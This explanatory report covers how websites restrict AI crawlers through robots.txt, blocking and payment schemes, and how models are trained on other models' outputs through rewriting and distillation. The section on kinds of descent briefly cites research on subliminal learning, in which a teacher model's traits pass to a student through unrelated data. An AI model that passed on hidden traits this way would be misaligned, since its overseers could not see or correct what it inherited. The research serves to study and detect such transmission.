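# Closed websites and AI models trained on other models' outputs: causes, inherited traits and detection

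## Where training data comes from, and what it means to learn from another model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from text. For years, most of that text came from the open web, where people had written it for other people. Now many website owners block the software that collects their pages, or ask for payment, and many developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Judging whether the first change caused the second, and whether models pick up unwanted traits from other models' text, requires some knowledge of how training works.

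### From web text to a chatbot

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which start at more or less random values and are adjusted by training. At each position in a training text, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows and computes its negative logarithm, called the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

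Pretraining repeats this procedure over a very large amount of text. Few developers publish their full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models in two sizes. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. A shorter stage, called midtraining, then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, programming and question answering, and a further stage trained the models on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

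Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained the base model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this last phase at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the amount in pretraining. For the larger model, the split in time was less uneven, with about 47 of 56 days going to the base model and about nine to fine-tuning.

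### Crawlers, robots.txt and Common Crawl

A crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches the pages, extracts the links in them and follows those in turn. Search engines have depended on crawlers since the 1990s, and the convention for restraining them is nearly as old. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later wrote it up as an internet standard. The owner of a site places a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site, with lines such as these:

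```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first pair is a request for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text, to stay away from the whole site. The second is a request for every crawler without its own entry to keep out of one folder. If a site has no such file, a crawler may fetch anything.

The robots.txt standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler that ignores the file will still receive the pages unless the owner has put up a real barrier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) also stress this dependence on good faith in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They found GPTBot fully disallowed on about a tenth of the million most visited sites. They also separate crawlers by purpose. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot gather training text, while ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone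 asks a chatbot about it, so an owner can block one kind and allow the other.

CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, may be the name in robots.txt with the widest consequences. Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) traces it to Gil Elbaz, who left Google in 2007 worried that the company's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". AI developers became its main users only much later. Its August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Common Crawl warns that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

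Crawling at this scale is hard to do alone. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Baack found that almost every other developer that discloses anything about its training data appears to use Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Large companies with their own crawlers may use it too. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* relays an investigation by The Atlantic that lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the developers that trained on the archive. Common Crawl has called several claims in the Atlantic article false and misleading.

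Developers filter the raw archive, which is full of navigation menus, spam and copies, or use a version that someone else has filtered, such as Google's C4 or the more recent FineWeb. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that rules against spam, repetition and languages other than English cut the pool by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A good page can therefore count for several ordinary ones in training, so a tally of closed websites that treats all pages alike may overstate or understate the loss. Because so many training sets start from the same archive, an owner who tells CCBot not to crawl a site keeps its new pages out of all the training sets built from later snapshots, provided the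 crawler complies.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Training text can also be synthetic, meaning that it comes from a model. The model may write the text from scratch, as with exercises and their solutions, or reword a page that a human wrote. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains both kinds, including 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers derived from Reddit posts and 1.87 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning from QwQ, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

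Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large, slow model into a small one that took less computation to run. Developers who train on synthetic data don't always want to imitate the model that produced it; they may just want more algebra problems. But the student is trained on both the algebra and the teacher's manner of writing it, so it may inherit traits the developer didn't intend to copy.

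In its original form, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Write p<sub>T</sub>(k) for the probability that the teacher gives to candidate k and p<sub>S</sub>(k) for the student's. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

The divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise. For a language model, the training program computes it at every position in a text and adds up the results. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the classical method as adding the divergence, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary loss on the correct answer.

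A model's probabilities are useful for training another model even when the right answer is known, because the probabilities it gives to wrong answers also carry information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained the normal way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they adjusted one setting to correct its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s had come from the small probability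 of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

Distillation can also work from text alone. The teacher writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the student trains on that answer exactly as it would on a web page, with the usual next-word loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Nothing in this formula mentions the teacher. Only the authorship of y has changed.

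Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too", and the teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "salty" 0.2 and "thin" 0.1. An untrained student gives each a third. A model computes each word's probability from a raw score, and Hinton and colleagues show that, in the simplest setting, the training pressure on each score is the target probability minus the student's own. The table compares the pressure when the student learns from all three probabilities with the pressure when it learns from one word drawn from them, here "hot".

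| Next word | Teacher | Student at the start | Pressure from the probabilities | Pressure from the one word "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| salty | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| thin | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can settle at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where training no longer changes its predictions. A single word sampled from the teacher doesn't show the student that "salty" is twice as likely as "thin", so when that word is the teacher's favourite, training lowers both by the same amount. One time in ten the sampled word will be "thin", and training then moves the student away from the teacher's favourite.

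More draws correct this slowly. Averaged over many draws, the single-word loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect, so in the long run both methods train the student toward the same target. But ten draws will miss "thin" altogether about 35 per cent of the time. In real text, a long passage seldom recurs word for word, so the student usually gets only one draw per context and has to combine what it learns from similar contexts.

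Training a student model on a teacher's text can work as well as training it on the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried both for machine translation. For the text method, they trained students on a single translation per sentence, the best one found by a search through the teacher's candidates. Such a translation held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability for one language pair and 2.3 per cent for the other. Yet from English to German, this method worked better than matching probabilities word by word, and a much smaller student roughly equalled the teacher. From Thai to English, the two methods did about equally well.

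That result matters because an outsider rarely has a choice. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, but a company that sells access to a model normally sends customers the finished text and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a model specialised in statistics, therefore trained on answers generated through a teacher's interface. Using generated text can also save computation for a developer who owns the teacher. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) explains that, for translation systems, computing the teacher's probabilities during the student's training means running the teacher repeatedly, whereas a developer can generate text once, store it and reuse it.

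### Two kinds of descent

People say loosely that one model is "based on" another, and the phrase hides a distinction that most tests of ancestry depend on.

A model descends by weights from another when its developer started with the other model's weights and changed them through further training, merging with a third model's weights, or compression. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of Olmo 3 models that began as exact copies of the same 7-billion-parameter base model. One was tuned for explicit reasoning, one was tuned for conversation, and one was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

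Olmo, by contrast, is related to QwQ through descent by outputs. The Allen Institute trained Olmo's base model partly on QwQ's reasoning but copied none of QwQ's weights. In this kind of descent, the teacher and student can differ in size, internal design and vocabulary. A model can also have ancestors of both kinds. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, got its weights from the Olmo base model and some of its training text from QwQ.

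Copying a model's weights and training on its outputs leave different traces. Someone who has both models' weights can compare them directly and look for a copy that further training has only partly altered. Training on outputs copies no weights, so the evidence has to come from the student's behaviour, its training data or the developer's records. Behaviour can mislead, because two models can resemble each other if they were trained on the same Common Crawl pages or learned from the same teacher. The distinction also matters for what a student inherits. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data unrelated to it, and a shared starting point is central to this effect.

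The account linking closed websites to inherited traits has four steps: websites restrict crawlers; developers, short of human text, turn to model output; the new models take on traits of the old ones; and investigators can later detect that one model learned from another. Each step needs its own evidence. Counts of robots.txt files show what site owners ask for, but they cannot explain why a developer generated a billion tokens of mathematics, which might have been worth doing even if every website were open. An experiment in which a trait passes from teacher to student does not show how often this happens in commercial models, whose training data few outsiders can inspect. A test that recognises a fine-tuned copy of a model may not work on a student that learned only from the model's text.

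## How websites shut out AI crawlers, and how much text they have closed

A website owner can ask AI crawlers to stay away, forbid them in the site's terms of service, block them at the network level, or charge them for access. These barriers differ mainly in what happens when a crawler ignores them.

### From a request to a price

A robots.txt rule is the weakest of these methods. The site's owner or hosting provider sets it, and many people who would want one don't know it exists. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that 59 per cent of the 203 professional artists they surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it was, though most did not trust AI companies to obey it.

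That distrust was mostly misplaced for the largest companies. Liu and colleagues monitored which crawlers obeyed the rules on websites that the researchers controlled. Crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl complied, but Bytespider, run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did not. They got no result for 16 of the 24 names on their list, either because the crawler never visited or because no crawler uses that name. Google-Extended, for example, is not a crawler. Google collects pages with Googlebot, its search engine's crawler, and an owner who disallows Google-Extended is asking Google not to train on pages that Googlebot still fetches. The owner cannot tell from the site's records whether Google complies.

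A test like this also misses crawlers that hide their names. In 2025 Cloudflare, an American company whose servers relay traffic for more than a fifth of all web domains, removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, Cloudflare had documented undeclared crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser. PPC Land also reports an August 2026 measurement by TollBit, a firm that sells publishers tools for charging bots. In Europe, 15 per cent of AI page fetchers reached addresses that the site had disallowed. These fetchers mostly serve chatbot users' questions, so the number is weak evidence about training crawlers.

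Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out, however, that text from a site that bars GPTBot can still enter training data if ChatGPT-User retrieves it for a user's conversation and the company trains on conversations. The companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such visits. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise to obey it from its description of ChatGPT-User, reasoning that a fetch at a user's request is not automated crawling. Two months later, Anthropic committed all three of its bots to obeying robots.txt.

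Terms of service can make distinctions that robots.txt has no standard way to express, such as permitting academic use but forbidding the building of competing products. But *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, notes that most crawlers ignore these terms. The terms therefore don't prevent collection, and they help the owner only if a dispute later reaches a court. They also often contradict the same site's robots.txt, so a company looking for permission can find two different answers.

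Network blocking is the first measure that withholds the page itself. The site's server checks each visitor's declared name, internet address or finer technical details, and sends crawlers an error message, a puzzle meant for humans, or even fake content. Many owners leave this to a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare's that receives a site's traffic first and passes on the acceptable requests. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, if the proxy recognises them. Liu and colleagues found gaps in the proxies' lists of AI crawlers, and also found that blocking could not stop training by Meta, Google or the data company Webz.io.

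Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI. Few sites block it, because they don't want to disappear from Google's search results. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* describes this as an unfair privilege and calls for separate crawlers. Developers whose own crawlers are blocked can also get pages through third parties such as Common Crawl, if the site allows its crawler, CCBot.

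Websites can also charge AI crawlers for access and block those that don't pay. Cloudflare opened a private trial of this approach, called Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. A participating site answers the crawler with the web's standard code for "payment required", and the crawler gets the page only if it pays. By December 2025 Cloudflare had added custom pricing and a directory that crawlers could use to find participating sites. Such a scheme can collect money only from crawlers that the site is able to block.

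All of these measures affect only future visits and do not remove existing copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, the part of the FineWeb training set that the AI company Hugging Face selected for its educational quality. They found that more than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages, though the text is still in the dataset.

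### The 2024 audit

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues made the first large count of closures. They traced the text in three public training sets drawn from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) back to the websites it came from. Their sample of about 14,000 domains combined the 3,950 or so that contributed the most tokens with 10,000 picked at random. For each domain, they looked up monthly copies of the robots.txt file and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024 in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages.

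In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three training sets came from domains that fully barred an AI crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the domains that contributed the most text, it rose within a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, depending on the training set. For news sites it rose from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which gave site owners specific names to block. Terms of service restricted far more text, some 45 to 55 per cent of all tokens, although terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

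Longpre and colleagues counted a token as restricted if its domain barred at least one of the organisations they tracked, so these figures are not quite the amount of text that AI developers have lost, though people often quote them that way. In the group of large domains behind C4, where they put the restricted share at 28 per cent or more, domains barring OpenAI accounted for 25.9 per cent of tokens, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, and 4.1 per cent for Meta. For a developer that relied on Common Crawl, the restricted share was therefore about half the headline figure. All of these tokens were already in a published dataset, and the audit measured how much a crawler that followed the sites' restrictions would have had to leave out if it had returned to them in April 2024.

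Longpre and colleagues projected that another 2 to 4 per cent of all tokens would be closed to crawlers by April 2025, along with another 7 to 11 per cent of those from the largest sources. Liu and colleagues followed sites that had stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years. They found that restrictions surged after the crawlers' names became public, then increased only slowly. Some sites lifted their restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals.

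### Which sites close

In October 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported a count of websites instead of tokens. They covered the million sites that Google Chrome users visit most, which account for 95 per cent of the browser's page loads. They fetched each site's robots.txt file in September 2025 and used Common Crawl's archive of older files to follow the trend back to January 2023.

Among the major training crawlers, GPTBot was fully barred by the most sites (10.6 per cent), followed by CCBot (9.5 per cent), ClaudeBot (9.1 per cent) and Google-Extended (8.9 per cent). Googlebot was barred by 4.0 per cent, so some of the refusals probably come from owners who want no crawlers of any kind. Only 55.6 per cent of the sites had a robots.txt file, and Cloudflare found one on just 37 per cent of the top 10,000 domains in its network.

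The figures that make up the average vary widely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings of 3,668 news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publications for political lean and accuracy.

| Websites | Share that fully bar GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
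| Outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets rated mixed | 8.4% |
| Outlets rated low | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |

An outlet with a high rating for accuracy was thus about fifteen times as likely to refuse GPTBot as one with a low rating. The ratings are one organisation's judgement, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if a good many outlets were rated differently. The obvious explanation is commercial, since a newspaper that pays reporters has something to sell, while a partisan site may welcome any reader, including a crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test this.

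To look for an effect on training data, they compared the FineWeb releases from 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. In a release of 170 billion tokens, roughly the size of the smaller one, that would be a drop from about 780 million tokens to about 440 million. Over the same period, the share of hyperpartisan material grew by 28.8 per cent of its starting level on the right and 18.6 per cent on the left.

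The direction of the change fits the pattern of refusals, but two releases five years apart are weak evidence that the refusals caused it. GPTBot did not exist until 2023, so any change in the first three years had other causes. Common Crawl also fetches a different selection of pages each time. Comparing outlets that blocked crawlers with similar outlets that did not would better separate these explanations.

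Bouchaud and Ramaciotti expected that closures might have lowered the quality of educational text, but they found no such decline. They drew 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the model that Hugging Face had used to select FineWeb-Edu. An average of 8.3 per cent of tokens reached 3, the score needed for selection, before 2022, and 9.7 per cent have done so since. However, the later period includes more than a year before the wave of closures, and the score measures educational style rather than factual accuracy. The figures also don't show how obeying the opt-outs affects a finished model's performance.

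### Cloudflare's changes in 2026

So many sites use Cloudflare that a change to its settings can close more pages than thousands of separate decisions by owners. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that about 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites now block AI training and under 1 per cent refuse search crawlers. Cloudflare is an interested party because it sells tools for managing bots, runs a marketplace in which AI companies pay publishers, and decides which crawlers to approve. Its statistics describe its own customers, who are offered a blocking option on their dashboard, so the 17 per cent does not show that refusals across the web have grown since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count.

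Cloudflare changed its plans twice over the summer, and some press reports describe rules that it later dropped. Its *Your site, your rules* (2026), published on 1 July, divided the bots that site owners could control into three classes: Search bots, which build an index; Agent bots, which act on a person's behalf; and Training bots, which collect text to train models. From 15 September, new domains would by default block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements. A crawler used for both search and training would have to satisfy both rules, so a site that blocked Training bots would also have blocked Googlebot, which serves both purposes. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported that existing free accounts would get the new defaults too, unless they opted out.

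On 21 August Cloudflare narrowed this. According to Lee's post *Say it once*, the Training setting now starts at "Disallow" if a customer adding a domain ticks a box stating that it earns money from pages with ads. Any other new domain starts with no restriction. The post describes no automatic switch for existing free accounts and no default against Agent bots. Owners can change the setting at any time.

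On 15 September Cloudflare settled what each choice does. Rijo lists four settings for Training, with these effects:

| Setting | Crawlers used only for training, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Access | Access |
| Disallow AI Training | No access | Access for search, plus a robots.txt request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | No access to those pages | No access to those pages |
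| Block | No access | No access, even for search |

The new default applies to new domains whose owners identify them as ad-funded. It blocks dedicated training crawlers on those domains, while Google, Apple and Microsoft still receive the pages, along with a request. Rijo adds that sites that already blocked training now publish the same request.

Google, Apple and Microsoft can choose whether to honour the opt-out. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) labels their crawlers "Accountable". *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already respect such opt-outs, but that Bing does not yet support the robots.txt rule. Rijo gives early 2027 as Microsoft's target. Lee had listed respect for a no-training preference among the conditions for keeping access, along with page-by-page reporting of what a company had made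 available for training, so Cloudflare seems to have accepted Microsoft partly because it promised to support the rule later.

Cloudflare also changed its payment plan in July. It had charged AI companies for each crawl, and the new plan, as Constantin (2026) summed it up in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, was to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. A trial version followed on 30 September. Under the scheme in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and passes on the money, so the amounts depend on the companies' own reports. The July plan covered answers, where a company can record which pages its system consulted. In training, text from millions of sites alters the same weights, and nobody can readily tell which page contributed to which answer.

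### What access costs

Sites that block AI crawlers can lose traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost roughly 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The same body of work also includes a much higher figure, 23.1 per cent of monthly visits, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

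Large publishers can sell access instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

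Such deals make closed websites harder to count, because a site can admit a company that has paid while refusing a university or a small developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others.

A developer that takes text without permission risks a lawsuit, but American courts have not settled how large that risk is. The main defence is fair use, which in US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use. William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for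 their books, but he added that copying protected works to train AI without permission would often be illegal.

Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Those claims were about how Anthropic had obtained the books; Alsup had already accepted the training itself. The sum is therefore not the price of training data, though it is sometimes taken as that.

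The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on 29 September 2026, finding that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The Rio Times noted in a November 2026 survey of the rulings that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the decision does not bind the larger cases. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month.

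## How one model's output becomes another model's training data

Model-written text gets into training data in four ways. Developers have a model write or rewrite text for pretraining, collect a stronger model's answers for fine-tuning, and use their own earlier models as teachers. Their crawlers also pick up web pages that other people produced with AI, in which case the developers didn't choose the model and usually don't know which one it was. The four overlap, since developers often use their own models to rewrite web pages for pretraining.

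### Rewriting the web for pretraining

The chip company Nvidia also trains models and publishes much of the data. Its December 2024 paper on the Nemotron-CC dataset is one of the fuller accounts of how rewriting works. Nvidia started with pages from Common Crawl, removed duplicates and used classifiers to sort the rest by quality. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model developed by Nvidia and the French company Mistral, then rewrote the best and worst pages. It rewrote the poor pages in cleaner, Wikipedia-style prose to preserve their facts. It turned each good page into several texts, including a condensed version, a list of facts, and a set of questions with answers. About 450 billion tokens of good pages yielded 1.5 trillion tokens of new text, and 400 billion tokens of poor pages yielded about 340 billion. The model generated 1.9 trillion of the finished dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens,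 or 30 per cent.

When a model rewrites a page written by a person, it changes the wording but keeps the facts, so rewriting extends the supply of human text but still depends on it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compared rewriting text with repeating it in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. A model trained on ten passes over the original text answered 23.8 per cent of short factual questions correctly. Ten passes over a single rewritten version of the same material gave 27.4 per cent, and one pass over each of ten different rewritings gave 28.9 per cent. Moonshot's software rewrote long documents in pieces and checked each result against the original for changes in meaning. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, but the report does not give the share that it rewrote or name the model that did the rewriting.

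Microsoft relied more heavily on model-written text for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. According to its technical report, rewritten web pages made up 15 per cent of the training tokens, other synthetic text 40 per cent, and ordinary web pages only 15 per cent. The rest was computer code and material such as academic papers and books.

Microsoft's team made the synthetic text by picking passages from web pages, books and code and having a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked solutions over several rounds of writing and revision. The team also generated several answers to each question drawn from the web, and dropped the question if the answers all agreed (too easy) or hardly agreed at all (too hard or too vague). They checked code by running it. This left about 290 billion distinct tokens of synthetic text, which the training program went through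 nearly 14 times, compared with 1.2 times for the ordinary web pages. A verbal habit in the synthetic text therefore had many more chances to influence Phi-4 than the same habit on a web page.

### Collecting a stronger model's answers

For fine-tuning, a developer needs far less text and can be more selective about it. Developers usually collect a set of prompts, send them to a strong model, discard the bad answers, and train the student model on the rest.

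*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) describes these steps unusually openly. The team, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to reproduce the mathematical ability of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. They began with olympiad-level problems and removed any that depended on an image, asked for a proof or had no labelled answer, which left problems with numerical answers. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the existing solutions into longer, more explicit ones. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on these solutions, to teach it the format, and then on long solutions from o1.

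The student solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 12, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. The paper's claim to have surpassed o1-preview on this test is therefore based on a difference of one problem, although the student also scored 87.2 per cent to o1-preview's 85.5 on an easier and much larger set.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues selected about 5,000 of o1's answers that contained reflection and self-correction, and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant, on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Although all the examples came from mathematics, the assistant's score on one set of open-ended questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on a test of general factual knowledge in Chinese fell from 69.1 to 62.7.

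Reuters cited this experiment in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings, published on 17 November. Reuters concluded that distillation in China has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies are writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training text in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents, and used the plans in training a smaller model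 to do the same.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Both reviews show that Chinese institutions have used American models' output openly enough to publish papers about it. The share of Chinese models that depend on the practice can't be estimated from either review, because Reuters looked for documents that described it.

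The amounts are small by the standards of pretraining, even in the larger projects that companies have disclosed:

| Project | Teacher | Weights the student started from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | o1 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 10,750 |
| DeepSeek's small R1 models, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own models | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama | About 800,000 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, April 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Phi-4 | More than 1.4 million |
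| Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, July 2025 | A later version of DeepSeek's R1 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | About 5 million |

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, the first widely used reasoning model with public weights, generated several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. Microsoft's 1.4 million examples totaled 8.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the roughly 10 trillion it had used to pretrain Phi-4.

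Microsoft reports that Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o, its teacher, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. A developer who checks the teacher's answers before training can leave out many of its mistakes, so the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average. Checking works best where a program can verify the result, as in arithmetic or code, and much less well for essays. Huang and colleagues' warning that a distilled student cannot outperform its teacher is therefore too strong. They also warn that a field which depends on distillation will stop inventing its own methods.

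### A developer's own models as teachers

Companies also train new models on the output of models they already own, which avoids disputes over permission. Alibaba used its older Qwen2.5 models to prepare training data for Qwen3, released in April 2025. One model that could process images extracted text from PDF-like documents, and another cleaned up the text. Alibaba reports that models specialised for mathematics and code then helped write "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in total.

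Alibaba then used the largest Qwen3 models to train the small ones. Each small model first trained on the large models' answers. It then generated its own answers, a large model computed its probabilities at every token, and training reduced the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. This second step corrects the small model's own mistakes by training it on how the large model would continue after them, information that is missing from the large model's answers. Alibaba reports that the method took about a tenth of the computing time needed to put a small model through the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

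A count of synthetic text would miss some of this influence. Google pretrained the largest version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from March 2025, on 14 trillion tokens with distillation, using another model as the teacher. At each position in the text, Google sampled 256 candidate tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and trained Gemma to match the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. Gemma therefore learned from another model's predictions even when the training text was a page that a person wrote in 2012. Google does not name the teacher in its Gemma report.

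Companies also train models on the outputs of their own models. DeepSeek's V3.2 report, from December 2025, describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base model, and using them to generate data for the final general model. The leading American companies also routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and sell the smaller copies as cheaper versions. Habits can be passed on along with abilities. OpenAI found that its models' unusually frequent use of the word "goblin" had spread partly through outputs reused as training data.

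### AI-written pages in the crawl

The accidental route starts when someone publishes a page that a chatbot wrote or helped to write. A crawler fetches it like any other page, and a fluent chatbot answer can pass the usual spam and quality filters. Unless the developer adds a detector for AI text, the page goes into the training set and is treated as human writing.

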